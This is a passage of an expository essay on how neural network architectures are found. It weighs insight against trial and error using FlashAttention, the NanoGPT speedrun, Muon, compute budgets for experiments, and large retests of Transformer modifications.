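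The remedy is to work on small blocks that fit into the fast memory. Softmax complicates this because each token's share depends on the sum over all the scores in its row, so the program keeps a running total and rescales it. Suppose a token's scores are 1, 2 and 4, and only two fit at a time. To avoid huge numbers, programs subtract the largest score before applying the exponential. For the first two scores, the largest is 2 and the sum is e⁻¹ + e⁰ = 1.368. When the 4 arrives, it becomes the largest, so the program multiplies the old sum by e²⁻⁴ and adds e⁰ for the new score, which gives 1.185. Computing all three together gives e⁻³ + e⁻² + e⁰, which is also 1.185.

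Dao and colleagues combined two established techniques, splitting work into blocks and recomputing scores during training rather than storing them, and proved that the result is exactly the same attention function. For N tokens, keys of length d and a fast memory of size M, their method needs on the order of N²d²/M transfers to and from slow memory, while the standard method needs on the order of Nd + N². Since d² is usually many times smaller than M, their method usually needs far fewer transfers. They also proved that no exact method can improve on their method's order of growth for every size of fast memory.

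Measurements agreed with the theory. On a medium-sized GPT-2, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic but moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3, and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. A small GPT-2 trained to the same quality in 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days for a widely used implementation. The researchers still had to find a good block size by experiment and check that rounding errors didn't disturb training, but they didn't have to search for a variant with good accuracy, because the accuracy could not change.

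FlashAttention is a weaker example of design by insight than it looks, because it computes the same function as standard attention and is therefore a better algorithm for an existing architecture rather than a new architecture. Dao and colleagues also built a sparse version that leaves out parts of the attention matrix. This changes the function, so a proof about memory traffic could not show how accurate the model would be. They had to train it on a set of long-text and image tasks to learn that its average accuracy (59.6%) was about the same as a standard Transformer's (59.3%).

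However, FlashAttention did change what other people tried. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) credits the FlashAttention family with a shift towards treating hardware as a constraint from the start. An insight like this gives researchers a better target for further trials.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Four famous papers make a poor sample because they are famous for designs that worked. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has a longer record, including changes too small for a paper. The model starts from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and has to reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Contestants use eight NVIDIA H100 processors.

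The rules in the contest's code repository, *modded nanogpt*, let contestants change nearly everything, including the architecture, but not the stream of training and validation text. Contestants have to repeat their runs until they can show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target, so one lucky seed isn't enough. Every record comes with its code, which the next contestant builds on. The speedrun therefore performs all four functions of a search in public, and its contestants share an objective, which the wider community lacks.

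Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In April 2026 METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, classified each record by where its idea came from.

| Origin | Meaning | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Applied directly from a paper or software library | FlashAttention 3 | 6.7× |
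| Adapted | Existing idea with significant changes | Skip connections from an image network called U-Net | 3.0× |
| Invented | Core idea began in the speedrun | The Muon optimizer | 1.6× |

These factors multiply because each improvement shortens the remaining time. Dividing 45 minutes by 6.7 leaves 6.7 minutes, dividing that by 3.0 leaves 2.2, and dividing that by 1.6 leaves 1.4, which matches the record apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for just over half of the progress and adapted ones for just under a third.

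METR also graded each idea by depth. Shallow changes include updating a library or adjusting one number, and moderate ones take some expertise. Together, shallow and moderate changes produced a speed-up of about 21-fold out of the total 31-fold, so deeper ideas contributed a factor of only about 1.5. One record, which ran 30% faster, came mainly from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool.

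The classification shows that borrowing matters a great deal, but it can't show whether the borrowed ideas first came from insight or from trial. Insight may therefore still matter. "Shallow" describes only the contestant's work, and the people who wrote FlexAttention had already done the difficult part. FlashAttention 3 counts as an import here, although it belongs to a family that began with a derivation.

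The first 20 records, up to January 2025, mostly brought the program up to date with published research, and Muon was the only invention among them. Of the later records, 33% were inventions, perhaps because contestants had used up the published ideas that were easy to borrow. By then the training time was already down to about three minutes, and all the later records together only roughly halved it. Muon alone had made training about 1.35 times as fast. If that figure is right, the later inventions together sped it up by a factor of about 1.2.

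The main limit of this evidence is that only successful attempts become records, so nobody knows how many ideas of each kind failed. Prime Intellect, a company that ran some of the AI agents now competing, released about 10,000 logs of their runs, but no such archive exists for the human contestants. A single author classified the records, with help from an AI coding tool, and some of the decisions could have gone the other way. For example, one "invented" component, which adds information about pairs of neighbouring tokens to each layer, combines a 2017 technique with ideas from DeepSeek. The records also cover low-level code and training methods as well as architecture. A model with 124 million weights is tiny, so many of the tricks that speed it up may not help a large one.

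### How one record-setter worked

A contestant's account partly makes up for the lack of information about failures. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (Larry Dial, 2025) describes a series of records, most of them set by Dial, who did not work in AI and had been studying language models for about six months.

At first Dial tried to predict how each idea would turn out, but this wasn't worth the effort. Dial later asked only whether an idea was plausible, then tested it as soon as possible, on the principle that a good idea usually comes after twenty bad ones. This supports the middle claim, though it is one person's experience on a task where a test takes minutes. Someone whose tests cost a million dollars would have more reason to think first.

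Dial recommends starting from data about what the model is doing. For example, attention heads often learn to attend only to the previous token, which takes a lot of computation for such simple information. Dial added a component that uses little computation to mix some of the previous token into each token, and the model learned to mix in about 7% on average. Another contestant removed the first feed-forward layer after an ablation showed that removing it hurt performance least.

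At least one gain had no clear explanation. The program ran noticeably faster with 56 or 72 parameters of a certain kind than with 64. Dial suspects this has to do with how the processor reads memory, but isn't sure.

### Muon's path into large models

Muon is the most successful idea to spread beyond the speedrun. It is an optimizer, the rule that turns the error signal into changes to the weights, rather than an architecture, but its history is unusually easy to follow from first idea to wide adoption.

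Ordinary optimizers tend to produce changes that are strong in a few directions and weak in the others. Muon makes the directions about equally strong. Any table of changes G can be written as USVᵀ, where U and Vᵀ contain directions and S contains their strengths. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ. Keller Jordan, who led the work, and six co-authors speculated that this helps the network learn from rare but useful directions.

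Calculating UVᵀ exactly is too slow, so Muon repeats a short formula five times. Theory explains why this works. Each repetition applies the polynomial ax + bx³ + cx⁵ to every strength x, and with suitable a, b and c all the strengths move towards 1. Experiments then showed that an error of up to about 0.3 did no visible harm, so the developers could choose coefficients that bring the strengths near 1 in fewer steps. Other decisions came from trials alone. *Muon optimizer*, Jordan's code page for the project, recommends an older optimizer, AdamW, for the network's input and output layers. The developers knew of no theory that predicted this for the output layer.

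METR's classification lists the optimizer Muon as invented. It is an invention in the ordinary sense, but it also borrows a lot from earlier work. Researchers had published similar methods in 2015 and 2022. The 2022 paper reported that its version performed worse than a well-tuned standard optimizer, and few people noticed it. Muon applies the steps in a different order, which works better, and uses a calculation that needs much less compute. Two other researchers had already suggested that calculation for a related optimizer.

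Muon set its first language-model speedrun record in October 2024. Jordan's team then found it still helped at 1.5 billion weights, reaching in 10 hours a level of performance that took AdamW 13.3 hours. *MuonAll* (2025) recounts how researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot scaled it up much further. They adjusted the size of the updates and added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, then trained a model with 16 billion weights on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and another large Chinese model, GLM-4.5, were also trained with Muon in 2025. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a later article on speeding up Muon, says Muon is becoming the optimizer of choice for leading models. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 and 72 billion weights, although one type of layer still trained better with AdamW.

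At least one finding from a tiny model did transfer to larger ones, but it needed changes. Without weight decay, some weights in Moonshot's larger models grew too big over time. In the speedrun, ordinary weight decay did more harm than good, so someone relying on those results alone would have made the wrong changes.

### What guided variation means

These researchers didn't choose their variants at random, but they still had to test the quality of every design except FlashAttention. We can call this guided variation, meaning that the proposals succeed more often than random changes to the same baseline would. The guidance can come from a theory, a measurement, a borrowed result or a habit that nobody can explain. The definition shouldn't require an explanation, because Shazeer offered none for why his gates worked.

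Guidance can be measured by comparing researchers' changes with random ones. Suppose a program makes 1,000 random changes to a model and 10 of them are real improvements, a hit rate of 1%. Researchers then propose 50 changes to the same model and 5 are improvements, a hit rate of 10%. This would be strong evidence of guidance, because if their true hit rate were only 1%, they would have five or more successes in about one in 7,000 such experiments. One success in ten attempts would also be a 10% hit rate, but it would be weak evidence, because ten random changes would produce at least one improvement nearly one time in ten.

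The comparison has to use the same standard for both groups. If the test is so noisy that 5% of useless changes look like gains, the random program's hit rate will appear to be about 6%, and the researchers' advantage will look much smaller than it is. The speedrun's rule about repeated runs guards against this. The successes also have to be reasonably independent, since five versions of one good idea are weaker evidence of a researcher's judgement than five separate ideas.

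The harder problem is defining random search, because the result depends on which options the program can choose from. A program that chose at random among Shazeer's five gates would have beaten the baseline every time. It would look as good as Shazeer, but only because Shazeer had already picked the options. A program that could write any formula would almost always fail, and any researcher would look skilled by comparison. A fair test would fix the search space before anyone knows which parts are good, then give people and the program the same number of trials.

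The design histories count against Hull's view that deliberate changes succeed hardly more often than random ones. Liu and colleagues gained accuracy at most of their steps, but they were copying from a design that had already succeeded, and they may have left failed steps out of the paper. Their table therefore can't give a success rate, and neither can the 77 speedrun records.

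## How many trials stand behind a hand-designed architecture

Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts as well as successes. Nobody has published a full count of the attempts behind a famous hand-designed architecture, but researchers have measured parts of the total: the experiments in published papers, every training run in one project, and the computing bills of whole companies. The results differ by factors of thousands, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

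Many of the figures are in units of computing rather than trials. An operation is one addition or multiplication, and a GPU-hour is one graphics processor (GPU) working for an hour. Neither converts directly into a number of trials, because a single trial of a large model can take more computing than thousands of trials of a small one.

### What published papers report

The narrowest count includes only the experiments that researchers wrote up. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computation used in those experiments for 36 techniques behind two large open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Barnett chose techniques that the models' developers had used, rather than the most cited ones. For each technique, Barnett added up the operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including ablations.

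Eight of the 36 are changes to the architecture.

| Architecture change | Date | Operations in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm (a simpler layer normalization) | October 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| SwiGLU | February 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Rotary position embedding (marks positions by rotating queries and keys) | February 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Grouped-query attention (several heads share keys and values) | May 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
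| Rotary embedding adjusted for longer texts | September 2023 | 1.0 × 10²² |
| DeepSeekMoE (many small expert networks) | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention (compresses keys and values) | May 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |

The Transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight P100 processors, which is very little computing by today's standards. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues calculated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that training the larger of the two main models took about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 40% of Barnett's total, which leaves only 60% for the base model and its eighteen variants.

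Barnett found that operations per technique grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. But models grew much larger over the same period, which made each trial more expensive, so the extra spending doesn't show that researchers were running more trials.

The growth figure leaves out nine techniques that needed a negligible number of operations. One splits text into tokens. The other eight make training faster without changing the mathematical result, so their developers only had to time a few training steps. Even so, they often needed a lot of hardware. The processors used to test one method of dividing a model among many machines had more than 5,000 times the combined speed of the Transformer team's.

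The number of operations in a paper's experiments is a poor measure of search. Dao and colleagues didn't have to search for accuracy when they developed FlashAttention, yet the experiments in their paper took 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about fifteen times the Transformer paper's total. They used much of this compute to show that the method works in real training. Researchers run experiments partly to demonstrate their results to readers, and may run them after the search is over.

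Barnett's figures also leave out three large items: experiments that failed or never reached the paper, earlier research that the technique builds on, and later tests on bigger models. Barnett therefore calls the figures a lower bound on the computing that researchers used. The discoveries might still have been possible with less computing than the figures show, because researchers who had less might have used it more efficiently.

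The 36 entries total about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. All the published experiments behind the 36 techniques would then amount to between 3% and 15% of that one run, which would make the community's search small if these experiments were the whole of it.

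### 4,789 training jobs for one paper

Researchers very rarely report how much training came before their published results. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) are an exception. For *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, they went through the logs of all the training behind an earlier paper by Strubell and others, which introduced a model that labels the grammar of a sentence and identifies who did what to whom. The earlier paper won a best-paper award at a major language-processing conference in 2018.

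Over the project's 172 days of training, the researchers ran 4,789 jobs. The shortest crashed after three minutes, and the longest ran for nine days. Together they used 239,942 GPU-hours, equivalent to 27 years on a single GPU or about 60 GPUs running day and night for the whole period.

A single training run took 120 GPU-hours, so developing the model took about 2,000 times as much computing. At 2019 cloud prices, one run cost between $52 and $175, and the whole project cost between $103,000 and $350,000.

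Most of the 4,789 jobs that Strubell and colleagues report probably didn't test a new architecture. The researchers ran them as 123 grid searches, which train a model with every combination of a few settings. Three learning rates and four layer widths, for example, make twelve jobs. Layer width is part of the architecture, but the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, isn't. Strubell and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of setting, so 4,789 is best read as an upper limit on the number of architecture trials.

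A count of trials can't simply leave out tuning runs, because a good variant can lose to the baseline if its learning rate is wrong. Researchers may need a dozen jobs to judge one architecture fairly, even though those jobs test only one idea about its design.

This is also just one project, from a time when a competitive language model could train on a single graphics processor in less than a week. It shows that a hand-designed model can have thousands of unpublished runs behind it, but not how often this happens.

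### The cost of an automated search

The same 2019 paper became much better known for its estimate of the carbon emissions from neural architecture search. Strubell and colleagues estimated that Google's search for the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the 2017 design, emitted 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, fuel included. They noted that the resulting model improved the best translation score by only 0.1 BLEU.

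Strubell and colleagues' estimate was 18.7 times too high for two reasons. They had assumed that the search trained each candidate at full size, but it used the smaller base model, which cut the compute for each training step by a factor of 2.3. It also used an eighth of the data per step. Patterson's team knew this because it included the researchers who had run the search, and it conceded that the necessary details were scattered over several sections of the original paper.

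Patterson and colleagues also give a larger, 88-fold correction that includes Google's faster processors and more efficient data center. Those differences matter for emissions, but the right correction for the size of the search is 18.7-fold, because a cleaner or more efficient data center doesn't reduce the number of trials.

Neither correction changes the number of candidates, which was about 15,000. The program stopped training over 13,000 of them at the first checkpoint. This early stopping cut the search from 3.6 billion training steps to 979 million. The researchers then trained the best 20 candidates in full.

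On P100 processors, the Evolved Transformer search would have taken 117,780 GPU-hours, about half of what the 4,789 hand-run jobs took. The comparison is rough because the hand-run project used different processors, and because the search figure leaves out any experiments people probably ran to develop the search program. Still, an ordinary research project with no search program used a similar number of GPU-hours to a search that critics often cite as an example of extravagant automated search.

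With weight sharing, the number of candidates no longer determined how much compute a search used. In *Understanding and Simplifying One-Shot Architecture Search*, Bender, Kindermans and colleagues (2018) trained one shared network on 16 P100s to score designs from a space of about six billion possible cells. These candidates had no training runs of their own, so they aren't trials in the sense used here. Someone could score ten thousand designs this way and truthfully report either ten thousand candidates or one large training run.

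### How much companies spend on experiments

Training a large model now costs too much to repeat thousands of times, so developers test their ideas on smaller models or shorter runs. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* gives an unusually complete account of this testing for SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights that the company released in 2025.

The main training run took 276,480 GPU-hours. Ablations and debugging took another 161,280, including 115,200 for the ablations. The team ran over 100 ablations, some on the choice of training text and others on the architecture. It followed the rule of testing every change, however small. For most architecture tests, it trained a model with 1 billion weights on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight H100 processors.

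One SmolLM3 ablation takes about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is nearly seven times the operations used for everything in the Transformer paper. The hundred or so SmolLM3 ablations therefore used far more computing than the Evolved Transformer search used on 15,000 candidates. Ranking projects by operations can almost reverse their order by number of trials.

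A small test is useful only if its result transfers to the full model. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can safely be dropped, but one that helps needs a longer test before it can be trusted. Successful ideas therefore take more compute to test than failed ones.

At larger companies, experiments and other development work take up most of the research computing budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

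| Company | Period | Spending on computing for research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

For every dollar that OpenAI spent on the final training of released models, it spent about nine on other research and development. MiniMax spent a larger share of its research and development money on final training, but its figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Without that model, the share would be about 12%. The higher share might mean that a company behind the leaders can copy what works and skip some experiments, but Z.ai was also behind, and its share was close to OpenAI's.

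These percentages don't measure architecture search directly, because the remaining money also paid for generating artificial training data, for basic research and for models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu add that processors sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so the experiments' share of operations is probably lower than their share of spending.

The OpenAI figure is also less certain than it looks. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents for investors, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024. The reports gave a $1 billion charge for research computing, part of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, and so counted $2 billion.

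Spending has grown quickly since. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. It also reports that the company committed about $50 billion for 2026 to computing of all kinds, including running models for users, which is roughly three times the total for the year before.

If OpenAI's experiments resemble SmolLM3's, much of this money pays for larger trials rather than more of them. That would count somewhat against the middle claim, at least for the largest models, because a team that can run only a hundred tests depends more on choosing them well than a program that can try 15,000 candidates does.

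### The Transformer against a search program

Published figures allow one direct comparison between a hand-designed architecture and an automated search. According to Bender and colleagues, the search behind the NASNet image classifiers used 450 GPUs for four days, or 43,200 GPU-hours.

Converting this into operations requires assuming a speed. At 3 × 10¹² operations per second, each processor performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations in an hour, and the whole search comes to about 5 × 10²⁰. This is roughly twelve times the 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in the Transformer paper. The assumed speed may be too low. Patterson and colleagues measured between 4.7 × 10¹² and 6.7 × 10¹² operations per second on P100s training Transformers, which would make the search 18 to 26 times the Transformer paper's figure. The Evolved Transformer search, at 2.9 × 10²¹ operations, was about 73 times that figure.

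According to published figures, a single automated search used much more computing than the Transformer, the most influential hand-designed architecture of the past decade. Someone who believes the Transformer came from insight could cite this as evidence.

But the Transformer figure covers only the models in the paper. Training the base model took 12 hours on eight GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours. If the NASNet search used processors of similar speed, it took as much compute as training the base Transformer 450 times, and the Evolved Transformer search took as much as training it about 1,230 times. How hand design compares with these searches depends on whether the Transformer team trained hundreds of models that they left out of the paper.

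The Transformer team may well have used as much compute as the NASNet search. "Attention Is All You Need" credits Niki Parmar with "countless" model variants. Training the base Transformer took about as much compute as training the grammar model in Strubell's study, which took 120 GPU-hours and was developed over 4,789 jobs. A tenth as many full training runs of the base Transformer would match the compute of the NASNet search. But researchers often stop bad runs early, and the Transformer team may have had a much clearer idea of what to build. The paper doesn't give enough information to tell how much compute the team used.

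SmolLM3's total computing, main run included, was only 1.6 times that of its main run. Applying that ratio to the larger Transformer gives 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than the paper itself reports. The ratio from Strubell's project would give 3.2 × 10²², about eleven times the Evolved Transformer search. The two estimates differ more than a thousandfold, so we can't tell from the available records whether the Transformer took more search than an automated design.

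Counting earlier work makes the total larger still. The attention and residual connections that the Transformer team borrowed took trials to develop, as did the designs before those, and there is no obvious place to stop counting. The NASNet search also relied on operations that people had developed by hand, so its total would grow too. A fair comparison has to stop at the same point for both. If it counts only the design and its close predecessors, most of the evidence for a massive human search has to come from unpublished runs and other groups' work, which are the least well recorded.

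### From single papers to the whole field

Many researchers take part in the community search. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290 of them, compared with 9,467 submissions in 2020 (*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, NeurIPS, 2025). But most submissions don't propose a new architecture, and some are papers that another conference had already rejected.

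The number of papers alone gives little idea of how many trials were run. Suppose one in twenty of the 2025 submissions, or about 1,080 papers, tested new architectures. If each had 20 trials behind it, about as many as the Transformer paper reports, the conference's total for the year would be about 22,000, only about 1.5 times as many as the Evolved Transformer search scored. If each had 4,789 trials, the total would be over 5 million. Both the share of papers and the number of trials per paper are assumptions, but changing the trials per paper from 20 to 4,789 multiplies the total by about 240.

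Even if the field has run 5 million trials, its effective search may be much smaller, because two groups at NeurIPS may unknowingly repeat each other's failures. In the Evolved Transformer search, by contrast, the program scored all the candidates on the same task and used the results to choose the next ones.

Better records would answer part of the question. Strubell and colleagues recommended that researchers report training time and how sensitive a model is to its settings. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers about how much of their computing ends up in their papers. Patterson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the full cost of developing a model was "rarely, if ever" reported, and that outsiders could not check such a figure. They hoped researchers could instead find rules of thumb for estimating it from the cost of the final training. Exploration cost about as much as the final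 training in one automated search at Google, but about 2,000 times as much in Strubell's project, so a single rule is unlikely to fit both.

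## How publication and adoption pick the winners

A new architecture becomes standard only if reviewers accept it for publication and the people who build models later choose to use it.

Publication is a much looser filter than adoption. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its submissions in 2025, and inventors can usually support a new design with their own experiments against a baseline they chose. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) describes the template that Meta's Llama 3 shares with the Chinese model Qwen2.5, a stack of Transformer layers in which rotary position embedding, RMSNorm and SwiGLU replace three of the original parts. Most of the many other modifications published since 2017 never reached a widely used model.

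A search works only if its selection step favours better designs. One way to check this is to retest published designs under equal conditions, as two groups have done.

### Forty modifications in one codebase

Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google published the first large retest, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, in 2021. They built more than 40 modifications in one codebase and compared them with a Transformer of 223 million weights. They nearly always used the same training settings, and most variants had about as many weights or operations as the baseline. The researchers measured loss on held-out web text and performance on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

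Most of the modifications that Narang's team tested did not help. Some of the successful ones were small changes, such as RMSNorm and gated feed-forward layers like SwiGLU. Others gained accuracy with more weights or slower computation. The rest had been invented in the codebase the team used, which suggests that a design's success may depend on details of the code around it.

The Evolved Transformer, which a search program had picked from about 15,000 candidates, also did badly. Its final loss was 1.863, against 1.838 for the baseline, and its translation score was practically the same (26.58 BLEU, against 26.62). It did score higher than the baseline on the language-understanding benchmark.

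Narang and colleagues considered whether problems with their own experiment could explain the results. They might have built the designs incorrectly, so they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. The settings might also have suited the baseline better than the variants, so the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. Only two did better than the first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182 after the same amount of training. They concluded that modifications often fail to transfer to other code and tasks.

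### Nineteen modifications at 1.2 billion weights

By 2026 researchers had proposed many newer designs and were testing them on larger models. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent. They tested 19 modifications, although they refer to 20 because they count the unchanged baseline.

The baseline had 1.2 billion weights and followed the Llama template. Zhao and colleagues trained every variant on about 23 billion tokens with the same recipe, and the computation per training step differed by at most 0.13%. They measured average accuracy on 12 tasks, including common-sense questions, school science and reading comprehension.

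Three baseline runs with different seeds scored 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853. Their mean was 0.4829, and their standard deviation, 0.00208, served as the noise floor. The table shows each variant's difference from the baseline. The last column gives the results for the 12 variants that the researchers tested again with 3 billion weights.

| Modification | What it changes | Difference at 1.2 billion | Difference at 3 billion |
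|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention shares to zero | +0.0093 | +0.0095 |
| HybridNorm | Normalizes before attention but after the feed-forward layer | +0.0067 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes queries and keys | +0.0053 | +0.0139 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes before and after each layer | +0.0051 | +0.0099 |
| ReLU² | Squares max(0, ·) and drops the gate | +0.0049 | +0.0093 |
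| Selective Attention | Learns to ignore distracting tokens | +0.0045 | +0.0107 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Combines two changes | +0.0034 | +0.0169 |
| Gated attention + QK-Norm | Adds a gate to the attention output | +0.0026 | – |
| Softmax-Cap | Limits extreme attention scores | +0.0025 | – |
| Selective + QK-Norm | Combines two changes | +0.0023 | +0.0118 |
| Value-Residual | Reuses the first layer's values | +0.0017 | – |
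| GeGLU | Uses a different curve in the gate | +0.0005 | – |
| DenseFormer | Averages all earlier layers | −0.0020 | – |
| Diff-Attn | Subtracts one attention pattern from another | −0.0050 | – |
| LayerScale | Starts each layer's contribution near zero | −0.0091 | – |
| HyperConnections | Adds a second residual path | −0.0203 | Training failed |
| AttnRes | Picks from earlier layers by attention | −0.0611 | −0.0667 |
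| SSMax | Rescales scores with text length | −0.0621 | Training failed |
| Sigmoid Attention | Replaces softmax | −0.1612 | −0.1803 |

Six of the 19 variants improved by more than two standard deviations, six got worse by more than that, and seven were within the noise. But even if none of the variants made a real difference, a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag at least one of them about 62% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁹). To account for this, Zhao and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Only the results for Softpick and HybridNorm remained significant.

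Softpick is a small change that subtracts from every attention share the amount each token would get if attention were split equally, then sets negative results to zero. With four tokens and shares of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03, it subtracts 0.25 from each, leaving 0.35, 0.05, 0 and 0. HybridNorm's training at 3 billion weights broke down within the first 3,500 steps with all three seeds, so only one of the 19 designs passed both tests.

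The larger test supports the other designs more than this count suggests. Seven of the retested variants had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion weights and finished training in the larger test, and all seven beat the baseline again. The three best all included QK-Norm, which had missed the corrected threshold in the smaller test. But Zhao and colleagues trained the 3-billion-weight baseline only once. If that run scored low by chance, all seven gains are inflated.

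They also found that validation loss, the usual measure of quality, can fail to reveal a bad design. Sigmoid Attention's loss was only about 2% above the baseline's, but its accuracy fell from 0.48 to 0.32. A researcher who looked only at loss might have kept it for further testing.

### How far to trust the retest

A noise floor from three runs is very uncertain. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.0011 to 0.013. Zhao and colleagues also ran three seeds each of QK-Norm and Softpick, whose scores varied less than the baseline's. If the noise is the same for all three designs, pooling their nine runs gives an estimate of 0.0017, with an upper limit of about 0.0036. At that upper limit, neither Softpick's first result nor HybridNorm's would survive the correction. Softpick does have some extra support, because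 each of its three runs beat every baseline run.

It is also unclear which sources of randomness the noise floor covers. The main text states that each seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the training data, but an appendix states that the order stayed fixed. If the appendix is right, the noise floor leaves out variation caused by data order.

The results for Sigmoid Attention are also inconsistent. In the appendix, it lost about 0.42 on one task and 0.03 to 0.08 on each of the other eleven, which averages to at most 0.11. The main results give an average loss of 0.16. Either figure would make it the worst of the 19.

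Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the settings for each variant. This keeps the comparison simple, but it favours the baseline, because people have spent years finding settings that suit Llama-style models. LayerScale's inventors, by contrast, adjusted their training recipe together with the new part. HyperConnections was also at a disadvantage because the shared code allowed only a simplified version.

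The baseline consists largely of earlier winners, so it is harder to beat than the 2017 Transformer. A low hit rate in 2026 may therefore partly mean that the field had already found the easy improvements. The 19 designs weren't a random sample of published ideas, and the two teams tested different designs by different standards, so their hit rates don't show whether published ideas have become better or worse.

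Even with these limits, the general pattern is hard to explain away. Each of the 19 variants either came with a published claim of improvement or combined parts already in use, but 13 showed no clear gain in the main test.

### The best of many useless variants

A published gain may fail to transfer because it depended on its original setting or because it was a chance result that the authors unintentionally selected.

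Suppose a group tries many variants that make no difference and reports the best one. With a noise floor of 0.00208, that variant's average apparent gain depends on how many the group tried.

| Useless variants tried | Expected best, in standard deviations | Apparent gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 1.84 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.0052 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.0067 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.0080 |

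The best of 1,000 useless variants would appear to gain 0.0067, exactly as much as HybridNorm did. HybridNorm's gain need not have been luck, because Zhao and colleagues tested only 19 variants, and any luck in the original paper's result wouldn't carry over to a fresh run. But a reader who saw the same gain in a new paper couldn't judge it without knowing how many variants the researchers had tried.

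The apparent gain from luck grows slowly with the number of attempts. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 adds only 0.0013, so luck is a poor explanation for large improvements. If the noise floor estimate is right, researchers would have to try about 180,000 useless variants for an even chance of one matching Softpick's 0.0093.

A second test removes most of the lucky winners. Suppose researchers try 1,000 variants, of which 10 are real improvements of 0.005 and the rest are useless, and they publish everything that beats the baseline by two standard deviations. About 7 real improvements and 23 useless variants will pass. If others then retrain each published design and apply the same threshold, about 4 real improvements and, on average, half a useless variant will remain. The share of real improvements rises from under a quarter to nearly nine tenths, but the two tests together reject more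 than half of the real improvements.

In this example the people who adopt designs do their own tests. If they simply copy whatever was published, the second filter does nothing.

### Failures that nobody counts

The Bonferroni correction requires the number of tests, which readers of a paper rarely know. If an author reports one variant and leaves out 999, readers will treat the result as a single test. Strubell's project ran 4,789 training jobs for one published model, so the number of unreported tests can be large, although most of those jobs probably tuned settings.

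The number of variants tried across the whole field also matters. If a thousand groups each try one useless variant and only the luckiest group publishes, that group has honestly reported its only experiment, but the published result is still the best of a thousand.

Researchers have several reasons to leave failures out. *Reproducibility* (2025) lists rejection by reviewers, the time it takes to write up a negative result, and the few citations it brings. The effect on the literature can be large. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. In 93% of them, the authors claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. That is one narrow field, and architecture papers may be better or worse.

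Some journals accept a study before anyone knows the result, which is the remedy Gencoglu and colleagues proposed for deep learning. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a comparison from psychology in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported a positive result, but only 44% of the 71 studies accepted in advance did. Some of that gap may come from researchers choosing advance acceptance for riskier ideas.

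Missing failures also lead groups to repeat each other's trials, and each repetition of a useless idea is another chance for a lucky score.

### Designs that suit existing hardware

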